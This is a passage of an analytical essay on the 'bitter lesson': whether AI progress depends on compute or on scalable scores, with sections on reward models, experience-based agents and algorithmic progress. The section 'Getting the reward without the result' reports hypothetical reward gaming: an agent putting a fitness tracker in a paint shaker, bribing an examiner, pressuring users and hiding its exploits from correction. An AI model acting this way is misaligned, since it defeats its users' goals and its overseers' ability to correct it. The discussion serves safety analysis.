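Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the key on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The estimate for a human researcher was 77 percent, after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the team had kept only the judgements they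 felt strongly about. A reward based on Fable's preferences would be weak, and even one based on experts' preferences would be wrong about many pairs, if there is a right answer at all.

The Center for AI Safety gives agents real freelance projects, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. When the test came out, the best agent's work was at least as good on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Fable 5, about double the figure for Opus 4.8. A client would still reject most of this work, but a sixfold increase is hard to reconcile with the view that progress stops where work can't be checked automatically.

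However, none of these results isolates carry-over, because the companies that train models on mathematics and code also train them on human preferences, rubrics and examples written by experts, and pretraining keeps improving. A better research plan from a newer model could come from any of these. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also points out that METR has too few judgement tasks to support a reliable trend yet. A direct test would be to take two copies of one pretrained model, train the first only on checkable problems and the second on judged work as well, and have people grade both on tasks that neither had practised.

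## Agents that learn from their own experience

Answer keys, human ratings and reward models all require human work. Sutton would rather an agent get its scores from what happens after it acts. When Patel asked him in 2025 what a scalable method looks like, he answered, "You try things, you see what works. No one has to tell you." He added that the method starts with a goal, because without one nothing counts as better or worse. Somebody still has to choose that goal, which is harder for most work than for chess.

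### Sensation, action and reward

Sutton describes an agent's life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards that repeat for as long as the agent runs. In his view, intelligence is the ability to change the actions so that the stream contains more reward.

The agent's knowledge is also about the stream, and consists of predictions about what will follow an action or which events tend to follow others. Suppose a delivery robot predicts that a lift will arrive 40 seconds after it presses the button, but the doors open after 55. The robot can measure the 15-second error, correct itself without asking anyone, and test the new prediction the next time it takes the lift. Sutton's 2001 principle is that an AI system must be able to check its own knowledge, and he thinks it can do so in this way. In pretraining, the correct answers also come from the data, but they are what a writer wrote rather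 than what happened after the model acted.

An accurate prediction doesn't settle whether the robot should take the lift or the stairs. For that it needs a reward, such as a point for every parcel it delivers on time. Sutton's basic agent has four parts:

- Perception turns raw sensations into a summary of the current situation.
- The transition model predicts what each action will lead to.
- The value function predicts how much reward lies ahead.
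- The policy chooses the actions, and the agent adjusts it as the value function's estimate rises or falls.

Patel doubted that rewards carry enough information for an agent to learn everything a new employee picks up. Sutton replied that the agent learns its transition model from all its sensations, and that reward is a small but crucial part of this. His reply would also answer Toby Ord's objection that right-or-wrong rewards carry very little information, if agents can learn good models. In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that no one in the field had built an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. That is too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero did this for board games and Atari. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on concepts that the agent discovers for itself.

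Sutton has a theory of how an agent can pursue a reward, but he says much less about where the reward comes from and has no theory of which reward the agent should have. He told Patel that "the reward function is arbitrary". A chess player's reward could be winning, and a squirrel's could be getting nuts, perhaps with an extra reward for understanding the environment better. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he explained that reward specifies the problem but not how to solve it.

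### Rewards from measurable consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, proposed where the rewards could come from. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led the work on AlphaGo Zero. They write that reinforcement learning mastered many simulated tasks that had a single, precise reward, but never extended to open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards. Language models then handled a wider range of tasks by learning from human data. This history favours the scoring reading, because Silver and Sutton describe the obstacle in terms of rewards and don't mention a shortage of compute.

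Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the action's consequences. A cook who reads a cake recipe and predicts it will be good is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward. People can still supply the score, as long as they have experienced the result.

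Their main example of success is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It shows that experience can produce far more data than people have, but in a field where results can be checked exactly. They argue that other fields have many usable measurements, including sales, exam results, energy consumption and heart rates.

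An assistant also has to pursue whatever its user wants. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment and produces the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. A simple version, with made-up numbers, is

$$r = w_H H + w_S S + w_T T$$

where H is the fall in resting heart rate, S the change in sleep, T the number of extra steps, and each w a weight that the network can change.

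| | Hard plan | Gentle plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute) | 3 | 2 |
| Change in sleep (hours a night) | −1 | +0.5 |
| Extra steps (thousands a day) | 5 | 3 |
| Reward with every weight at 1 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Reward with the sleep weight at 3 | 5 | 6.5 |

With equal weights, the agent learns to recommend the hard plan. The user follows it for a month and reports exhaustion. The network then raises the weight on sleep to 3, so the gentle plan now gets a higher reward. The user made only one complaint in a month that produced 30 days of tracker measurements. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning in this way, with the user's satisfaction as the top-level goal and the measurements as the means.

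Like a reward model, the network that combines the measurements has to predict what will satisfy a person. It has better information, because the user responds to results. But its predictions can still be wrong, and Silver and Sutton only sketched the idea, with no experiment to show how well it works under heavy optimisation.

### Why Sutton and Javed distrust synthetic data

Sutton and Javed argue that an agent has to keep learning after its initial training, however thorough that training was. Their reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Javed argued in a 2023 talk, according to a summary by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, that for many problems the agent is several orders of magnitude too small to represent the best way to behave. The world also contains other agents, and two equally complex minds can't fully model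 each other. An agent therefore has to use approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. A new employee, for example, has to learn on the job what particular clients like, because nobody could have taught that beforehand.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalised the idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treated the agent as a small program running inside a universal computer that also runs its environment. They proved that such an agent, whatever its capacity, is equivalent to one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states. They also proposed a score, interactivity, for how well an agent keeps adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. In their tests, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear ones did better as they grew, so making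 a network bigger is not enough by itself.

Javed's argument that the supply of human experts limits synthetic data follows from the same hypothesis. His example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Someone would have to work out what the right training data looks like before a program could generate it, whereas a drone that flies and listens could collect its own. The Sequoia host objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build those simulators and to fix them whenever real roads turned out to be different. He doesn't object to simulators that an agent learns for itself, because the agent can correct them from experience.

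The argument is convincing for things that nobody has recorded, such as how a robot's motors wear out. It is weaker where one machine can check another's output, as the proof checker did for AlphaProof. The argument also applies to rewards, because someone has to decide what earns the drone points. If the only rule is a penalty for collisions, the drone will learn to stay on the ground. Choosing the reward is a smaller job than designing all the training data, but it still takes someone who understands what the drone is for.

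### Oak Lab's plans

In 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, they want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Silver had left DeepMind in January to start Ineffable Intelligence, which Fortune (2026) listed among several new companies working on systems that learn continuously.

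Oak Lab's immediate problem is catastrophic forgetting. When a network learns from one new experience at a time, each update can damage what it already knew. Javed says that companies avoid this by pooling data from many users before each update, as the coding tool Cursor does, but a single agent has only its own stream. Sutton's remedy is to give every weight its own step size and let the network learn those sizes too:

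$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta_i$$

Here δ<sub>i</sub> is the correction to weight i calculated from the latest experience. If that correction is 2, a weight with a step size α<sub>i</sub> of 0.1 changes by 0.2, and one with a step size of 0.0001 changes by only 0.0002. Weights that hold reliable knowledge can then stay almost fixed while others change. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* reports that in the lab's first tests, a method of this kind learned the real pattern in a noisy stream, while standard training also fit the noise. A second technique keeps adding new units with random weights, so that the network always has new units it can use to learn new ideas.

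The 20-watt goal depends on computation becoming more energy-efficient, much as Sutton's essay relies on computation becoming cheaper. Javed acknowledges that today's memory chips would probably use more than 20 watts just to store a trillion parameters. Sutton estimates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a design that needs 2,000 watts today would then need about 20.

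These plans describe how an agent learns but don't specify what it should be rewarded for. Sutton's *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS) comes closest, with a design in which the agent sets itself subtasks based on features it has discovered. For example, a robot that had learned to recognise open doors might practise opening them. Such subtasks would give the robot many scores that no person designed, but it could judge whether opening doors was worth learning only by its main reward.

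### Choosing a reward for an office or a hospital

Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes profit, productivity and error rates, which often conflict in an office. An agent rewarded for monthly sales might sell customers things they will return the next month, and the company's accountants and customers would disagree about how well it was doing.

Suppose a hospital's agent earns 1 point for each day it shortens a patient's stay and loses points if the patient is readmitted. Sending a patient home two days early earns 2 points. If that raises the chance of readmission by 10 percentage points, a 10-point penalty subtracts only 1 point on average, so the agent learns to discharge patients early. A 30-point penalty subtracts 3 points on average, so the agent learns to keep them longer. The hospital can measure lengths of stay and readmissions exactly, but no measurement determines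 how many days in bed one readmission is worth. Silver and Sutton would let the user guide this choice. The user could be the patient, the doctor or the manager who pays for the software, and they may want different things.

### Slow, rare and costly consequences

Patel raised the case of a start-up founder, who may wait ten years for a payoff. Sutton answered that temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon, already handles such delays, because any step that raises the predicted outcome earns an immediate reward.

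This works in games because agents see many final results, which correct their predictions, but a founder sees only a handful of start-ups in a lifetime. Sutton points out that digital agents could share what they learn. But even if ten thousand copies each ran a company, they would spend the first ten years optimising a prediction that no ten-year result had tested.

An agent also needs a lot of experience to learn about rare consequences. Suppose one treatment causes a serious complication in 1 patient in 1,000 and another in 2 in 1,000. By the usual statistical standards, an agent would need to try each on about 23,500 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. About 47 patients on the worse treatment would suffer the complication, roughly twice as many as on the better one. More compute wouldn't much reduce the number of patients needed or the number harmed unless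 the agent could learn about the complication from some earlier sign.

Those patients would suffer from the agent's mistakes while it learned. Rogers makes this objection in her ICLR Blogposts essay, where she imagines a company training its customer-service chatbot on real customers, who would have to deal with its errors. She considers this a very good reason developers have so far avoided reinforcement learning in the real world. A chess program, by contrast, can lose millions of games against itself without harming anyone.

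An agent can partly avoid slow or harmful real-world trials by practising in a model it has learned from experience, although the model will be least reliable for events the agent has rarely seen. It can also start with tasks where mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. A programmer who ignores a bad suggestion from a coding tool, for example, loses a few seconds. Silver and Sutton accept that real consequences take time, and note that even an AI-designed drug needs trials that nobody can finish overnight. They see this delay as a possible safety benefit because it may slow AI self-improvement. It also seriously limits the bitter lesson, because extra chips can't speed up a clinical trial the way they can speed up the production of chess games.

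### Getting the reward without the result

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on making reinforcement learning agents safe, suggests ways an agent could cheat the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose. An agent rewarded for the steps on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to pressure the user into saying they are satisfied.

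Byrnes argues that letting the user adjust the weights doesn't solve this if the agent can exploit every available combination. In the fitness example, a paint shaker that adds 50,000 steps a day adds 50 points to the reward whether the weight on sleep is 1 or 3. The network could stop counting steps, but only after someone noticed what was happening.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver replies that an agent whose overall goal is human well-being would detect people's distress and change course, though he adds that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. He and Sutton also compare this kind of correction to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them. Byrnes agrees that it works today and will for some time, but he expects it to fail once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide what they are doing. Rewarding only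 short-term results would reduce the danger but sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested, more hopefully, that developers may have to largely solve reward gaming before agents can become extremely capable.

In his follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that reward functions are written in code, so a developer can't just state the goal in ordinary language. Developers can now have a language model judge behaviour against a written description, but the agent may then learn to exploit the judge.

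Byrnes is mainly worried about catastrophe, but an agent that games its reward is a problem for the bitter lesson even if it is harmless. Putting a user's fitness tracker in a paint shaker doesn't make the user fitter, however much compute the agent uses to refine the method. This is overoptimisation again, with a real-world measurement in place of a reward model. Grounding a reward removes the expert's prejudices about which methods will work, but it can't guarantee that the measurement is what the user cares about.

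### Whether Sutton accepts the outcome version

Sutton accepts the central claim of the outcome version of the premise, that a score should measure success rather than resemblance to what people do. He would add that an agent also learns a great deal by predicting what will happen. These predictions need no goal, and the agent can score them automatically by comparing them with what actually happens.

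The outcome version also requires as many scores as the available compute can use, and Sutton's position is weaker on this point. An agent gathers experience automatically, but outside a simulator it can do so only as fast as events happen. That may be fast enough for an agent that routes internet traffic, one of Sutton's own examples, but it is much too slow for one that has to learn which treatments keep people alive for another ten years.

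Agents that learn from experience still need a designed score, because people have to choose the reward by deciding what to measure and how much each measurement counts. This could save a great deal of labour, since one decision can guide millions of actions, and it would fit Sutton's 2026 advice to avoid methods that scale with human input. But the saving will shrink if stronger agents keep finding new ways to exploit the reward and people have to keep revising it.

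## What the cases share and what each reading explains

The seven cases differ in who made the score, what resources each score takes to produce, and how easily a system can get a high score without doing the task well.

| Case | Who made the score | Cost of one score | Did it exist before the breakthrough? | Can a system game it? | What had changed when the general method won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
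| Chess and Go | The rules of the game | Almost nothing once the game is over | Yes, by decades | No | Compute, and algorithms that could learn from millions of games |
| Speech recognition and computer vision | People who recorded, transcribed or labelled examples | Human work once per example, then almost nothing at each reuse | Yes, by a few years | A little, by fitting the test set or the labellers' mistakes | Larger labelled collections and faster processors |
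| Language-model pretraining | Writers, who had other purposes | Almost nothing | Yes, by decades | Hardly, though it also rewards repeating myths | Far more text and compute, and better network designs |
| Reasoning models with a checker | People who write answer keys and tests, or the rules of logic | Usually a little computing time | Yes | Yes, where the tests are incomplete | Pretrained models that sometimes succeeded unaided |
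| Reasoning models without an outside score | The model itself, or a coin toss | Almost nothing beyond the attempts | No lasting breakthrough yet | Yes, and long runs collapse | No lasting win yet |
| Work that people or models judge | Raters, and reward models that imitate them | A person's time, or a little compute | No reliable automatic score exists yet | Yes | Models have improved but still fall short of professionals |
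| Agents that learn from experience | People who choose the reward, then events in the world | Seconds to years of waiting | No breakthrough outside simulation and formal proof yet | Yes | No general win yet |

In the first four rows, a general method won, and each time the score came from outside the system. The last three rows have no comparable win. The scoring reading predicts this pattern, but seven cases is a small sample. Researchers have also only begun to try self-made rewards and real-world agents, so someone who believes in compute and data can answer that these two cases need more time.

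The table also shows that a score was never enough by itself. In all four cases where general methods won, the score already existed, sometimes for decades, and those methods still lost until something else changed.

### Mollick and Breunig on chess and the office

Breunig stated the scoring reading in reply to Mollick's essay on office work, *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*. Mollick starts with research by Ruthanne Huising on employees who mapped how their company actually worked. They found duplicated effort and whole processes whose output nobody used. The chief executive put his head on the table when a manager walked him through the map.

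Mollick suggests that companies may not have to untangle this kind of mess before software can take over the work, though they tend to assume they do. If the bitter lesson holds in offices, a company can define what a good sales report looks like, train an AI system to produce one, and let the system work out how to deal with the mess.

Mollick compared two agents to show what this might mean. The makers of Manus wrote hundreds of lines of instructions for it, including how to draw up a to-do list before starting. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent by reinforcement learning on finished results. Mollick asked both for a graph of the best human and computer chess ratings over time, and both produced one. When he asked for the same graph as a working spreadsheet, ChatGPT agent's version worked and Manus's had errors. He didn't claim to know which agent was better overall, but he predicted that ChatGPT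 agent would improve faster, because it needs only more chips and more examples, while Manus needs more careful crafting.

One pair of graphs is weak evidence, and Manus runs on Claude, so the comparison was between two general models, one with a lot of human advice added. But Mollick limited his argument to an organisation that "can define quality and provide enough examples".

Breunig objects that most organisations can't do the first, because any measure a company picks for its agents will be too crude and people will argue about it. Companies already set numerical goals for their staff, and a former Google employee advised him to write his quarterly goals late so he could include things he had already achieved.

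His other objection is that a company would also have to record the interactions behind good and bad results, so his argument only partly supports the scoring reading. On his account, an agent could fail in an office because of a bad score or missing records, and he gives no way to tell which.

Mollick left open whether organisations would turn out to be like chess. One of his readers, who consults for non-profits, commented that goals such as trust and participation are hard to measure and often conflict.

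Wei makes a broader claim, which he calls the verifier's law. He argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Karpathy similarly argues that a neural network can practise any task a computer can verify and become extremely good at it.

These claims are matters of degree, and *The bitter lesson boundary is a gradient, not a binary*, an undated personal note, ranks kinds of feedback on a scale. At the top are exact, automatic checks such as software tests, followed by rough proxies, feedback that users give when asked, late results such as whether a customer left, and finally anecdotes. The note conjectures that the lesson is strongest near the top and weakest at the bottom. According to the note, engineers can also move a task up the scale, for example by logging every correction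 a user makes. If they can usually do this, a missing score is a temporary obstacle.

### Amodei's seven ingredients

The compute-and-data reading begins with Sutton's claim that in the long run "the only thing that matters" is making use of computation. His account of speech recognition is less absolute. He says hand-built knowledge turned out to be a waste of time once researchers had both far more computing power and a way to use it well. He doesn't say what that way was, and his description fits a set of scored recordings as well as a new algorithm.

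Amodei's version is more explicit. In 2017, two years before Sutton's essay, he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026) that he still holds this view, which he considers basically the same as Sutton's. Clever techniques matter little, and only a few things matter a lot:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
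3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective function that can "scale to the moon"
6. and 7. techniques such as normalisation that keep the numbers inside the network stable, so that training doesn't break down as it grows

The fifth item amounts to a scalable score. Amodei's two examples are the next-word objective of pretraining and the goals of reinforcement learning. Within reinforcement learning, he distinguishes objective rewards, as in mathematics and coding, from more subjective ones based on human feedback.

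So Amodei, a leading advocate of scaling, agrees that a score is necessary, but he expects to find one more often than Breunig does. He treats the objective as something developers mostly have already, with a small remaining doubt about tasks that can't be verified, while Breunig thinks most of the working world lacks one.

Amodei also has a reason to think that training on a few good objectives will improve models at many other tasks. GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this type, trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Ability began to carry over to other kinds of text only with GPT-2, which trained on a much broader collection of web pages. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression that nobody had taught it. He expects reinforcement learning to follow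 the same course, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. If he is right, developers will need scores only for a broad enough sample of tasks, not for every kind of work.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI could broaden GPT-2's training text without changing the next-word objective. To broaden reinforcement learning, developers have to find a new reward for each new kind of task, and the rewards get worse as they move away from mathematics and code.

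### Every method needs some objective

A sceptic can object that the scoring reading is trivially true. Hand-built systems need scores too, since a phonetician who edits pronunciation rules has to know whether the last edit helped. The need for scores therefore can't explain why general methods beat hand-built systems.

Methods that learn from compute need far more scores than methods built on human knowledge. Deep Blue's builders could improve how it scored positions with their own judgement and some test games, while AlphaZero learned from 44 million games. More compute widens this gap. With a hundred times more compute, a phonetician still thinks of about as many new rules in a week, while a language model that follows the Chinchilla rule learns from ten times as many scored words. People can benefit from plentiful scores too, as Stockfish's developers did when they used tens of thousands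 of games to test each idea. But those developers could have carried on with far fewer, as Deep Blue's team did, while AlphaZero could not have.

A simple model shows why the quality of the score matters more as compute grows. Suppose a program generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that true quality and the score both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. The average quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above an ordinary one, is

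$$\rho \times m_N$$

where m<sub>N</sub> is the average height of the best of N random draws from a bell curve. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. With a good score (ρ = 0.9), choosing from 10 answers gives a result of about 1.4. With a poor one (ρ = 0.2), choosing from a million gives only about 1.0, despite a hundred thousand times as many attempts.

In this model, compute and score quality multiply each other, so a better score increases the benefit of each extra attempt, and vice versa. The model also overstates how well poor scores work, because it treats their errors as random and so leaves out overoptimisation.

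The objection therefore defeats only the weakest version of the premise, that some objective must be computable. Hand-built systems can work without large numbers of scores, so the objection doesn't affect the version that requires them.

### Why general methods won when they did

The rules of chess had supplied a score for decades before AlphaZero, so they can't explain why it arrived when it did. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He is probably right, because nobody could have built AlphaZero's specialised chips then.

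This suggests that having a score explains which fields the lesson holds in, and compute explains when it takes hold there. Other cases fit this explanation. IBM's speech group was counting which word followed which before 1984, but the first good chatbots needed much larger networks and the web. Mathematicians could have tested a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture at any time since 1939. Sutton also describes Go as following the same pattern as chess, delayed by 20 years.

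In speech recognition and vision, however, the means of scoring was new. DARPA's contestants in the 1970s had no common test, and nobody had 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories before ImageNet. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay for Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross found that, across a set of well-known AI advances, the breakthrough came on average about 18 years after the key algorithm was proposed, but less than three years after the key dataset became available. He suggests that a lack of datasets may have held the field back.

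One of his examples is DeepMind's program that matched people at 29 Atari games in 2015. It used a variant of a 23-year-old algorithm and a collection of more than 50 games that had been available for only two years. Although it is called a dataset, the collection consists of playable games with points, so it gave researchers a large supply of automatic scores.

The 18-year and three-year averages are limited evidence. Wissner-Gross started from successes, so he left out datasets that led nowhere and algorithms that worked at once. People also tend to build a large dataset when they can see that computers are nearly powerful enough to use it, so the gap would be short even if compute were the real constraint. Most of his datasets also supply examples as well as scores, so they fit either reading.

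The division between where and when is also too neat because producing scores takes compute. The rules of chess give a result only when somebody finishes a game, and AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to play its 44 million games. In 1950 there was a perfect way to score a chess program, but there were almost no scored games between programs. On this view, the scarce thing in chess was always scored games, and cheaper computation removed the shortage. It can't do so in a hospital, where each result has to wait for a patient to recover.

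### Fields where nobody can tell which method won

The victories Sutton cites come from fields with good measures, because a victory would be hard to recognize anywhere else. If one team used a general method to write a program that advises start-up founders, and another team used a hand-built method, nobody could tell which had won without a way to score the advice. The historical record would therefore look the same whether or not the lesson held in such fields.

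Researchers have noticed this bias in related work. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes Grace's 2013 study of progress in several fields, including chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical optimisation. Grace warned readers to treat the rates of improvement as optimistic, partly because progress is likely to be faster on problems with good measures, and fast progress attracts attention. Wei adds that a benchmark that is slow or hard to check reliably would struggle to become popular, so the famous benchmarks that AI has solved are also tasks that were easy to verify.

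Reinforcement learning research is itself an example. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that people still use variants of PPO, an algorithm from around 2016, because nobody can tell whether the replacements proposed over the past decade are better. Benchmarks are plentiful, but researchers care about them only as a sign of how an algorithm will do on some future problem, and they have no agreed way to turn the results into a ranking. Even 50 repeated runs can be too few for a statistically significant comparison.

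Researchers adopt new techniques that happen to accompany a famous success, and Vinitsky thinks some of them may well perform worse on the next problem. Computer vision avoided this because ImageNet was interesting in its own right and resembled the other problems people wanted to solve.

Nielsen points to a bias in the other direction. Nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators with deep learning, but people who count only "AI problems" leave such cases out. If a problem stops being called AI once hand-written code solves it, people will count few cases against the bitter lesson.

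The usual reply to the selection argument is that people can judge results without a score fast enough to train on. Epoch's staff graded a small number of tasks by hand, which was slow but enough to rank the models. Comparing two methods takes perhaps a few hundred judgements, while a training run takes millions. The two readings differ in exactly those fields where people can supply hundreds of judgements but not millions, so researchers can test the lesson there by experiment, even though they can't test it from history.

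Such a test should compare general methods with systems that researchers build from human knowledge, because Sutton claims that general methods beat those systems, not that they beat human professionals. Models fail to match a professional on most of the open-ended work that Epoch and the Center for AI Safety have tested, but no hand-built program comes close either. By Sutton's standard, general methods already lead in writing summaries and planning experiments, which counts in favour of the compute-and-data reading.

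The scoring reading is still consistent with this, because the models learned to do the work by training on other scores, including next-word prediction, software tests and human ratings. But that reading can no longer include the claim that the lesson applies to a field only if the field has its own scalable score. It supports only the weaker prediction that models will improve more slowly at work without such a score, and that it will be harder for them to surpass the people they learned from.

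### Whether a designed score is human knowledge

When people design a score, they may be building in the human knowledge that Sutton wants them to leave out. In his essay, he calls for agents that can "discover like we can", rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. A detailed rubric for a good medical explanation, for example, contains a lot of what doctors have discovered about explaining things.

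The defence that a score describes the goal and leaves the method open holds only for some scores. If a company trains a coding system with one point for each program that passes its tests, the reward does not favour any way of writing code. Adding half a point for short functions builds in an opinion about method, and the system will then reject a better program that contains a long function. Deep Blue's position score contained many such opinions, and it belongs to the knowledge that Sutton expected to be outperformed. The rule for checkmate contains no opinion about method, although people invented it too.

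The amount of human work also matters. One short set of rules was enough to score every game that AlphaZero played. A rubric that experts write for a single prompt is useful only for that prompt, so ten times as many prompts need ten times as many rubrics. Sutton now says a method should avoid this dependence on human input.

Patel put a version of this to Amodei. Some companies build practice environments that teach models to use particular products, such as Slack. Patel thought that a system with a human-like ability to learn wouldn't need them, and he read Sutton as saying that having to build in such skills is a sign of scaling the wrong thing. Amodei answered that the environments are a sample from which the model should generalise. He said Anthropic doesn't try to cover every skill this way, just as pretraining isn't meant to cover every possible sentence.

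If skills transfer well to new tasks, each skill takes less human effort as models grow, and scores designed by people are compatible with the bitter lesson. If skills transfer badly, developers will have to write environments for one office task at a time, much as phoneticians once wrote rules for speech recognition.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a general form of the complaint in his response to Sutton's essay. He considered how engineers design chips around particular networks to save power, and concluded that machine learning was "simply shifting where human intelligence needs to be applied". He thought solutions should be compared by their total cost, including people.

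Sutton has applied a similar test to language models. He called them a way of using massive computation but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" (quoted in Rogers's 2026 slides). He could consistently say the same about a model trained on thousands of expert-written rubrics. But if he said it about every designed score, he would also have to object to the rules of chess, which people designed too.

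### How much progress came from better algorithms

The compute-and-data reading has a problem unrelated to scoring. Some of the progress that people credit to compute came from better algorithms, and recent estimates of that share are high.

In 2024 the common view was still that compute contributed most to progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) judged that growth in compute had "likely dominated" the recent gains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. His statement carries some weight because he is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training,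 less than outsiders had assumed. That is still up to about 170 times as much as Chinchilla used.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the share. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is a little over half a unit. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

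$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of Llama models in which Meta had changed the compute but kept the training recipe the same, and the average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

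The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. On the central estimate, better algorithms and data account for a little over half of that progress. The remaining quarter of a unit corresponds to using about 4.5 times as much compute each year as the year before.

These numbers are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had only three families to estimate k from, and the yearly saving ranges from nothing to a factor of 50 depending on which family they used. They also assumed that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale.

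That assumption is probably wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so some of what counts as algorithmic progress would hardly exist without large amounts of compute.

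"Algorithmic progress" is also a misleading name. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, people use it for any reduction in the compute needed for a given capability, including reductions that come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better data and better models separately. They trained small models using different combinations of a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7.

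If the two factors multiply, they come to about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, far below the six a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. The small scale may explain part of the difference. Patel and Han think the main value of work on model design was in making very large training runs possible, since networks tend to break down in new ways as they grow. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text.

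All this contradicts the view that buying processors is enough. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020), by the blogger Beren, made that point early, arguing that a plain network of the 1990s type could not have classified ImageNet with any amount of compute then available, and that most advances came from new structures that could use more compute. Sutton can accept this, because he recommends methods that scale and somebody has to invent them. The transformer contains no theory of grammar, but its inventors used their understanding of how networks learn. Sutton's lesson is about knowledge of the domain, so it leaves a large place for this knowledge of learning.

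The evidence on algorithms also gives some support to the scoring reading, because researchers looking for better algorithms are running a search too and need a way to score the results. In pretraining they can use the loss, which Kaplan calls an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Patel and Han report that developers of recent text collections train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model's results. In reinforcement learning, Vinitsky says, researchers have no trustworthy ranking of algorithms and have stayed with close variants of a ten-year-old one. This contrast is what one would expect if progress in algorithms also depends on being able to score them, though other differences between the two areas may contribute, such as the noisier experiments in reinforcement learning.

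A lower pretraining loss doesn't always mean a more capable model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, where answers are scored on whether they are right or whether a person likes them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this scoring, because reinforcement learning also uses compute and the test settings differed between models.

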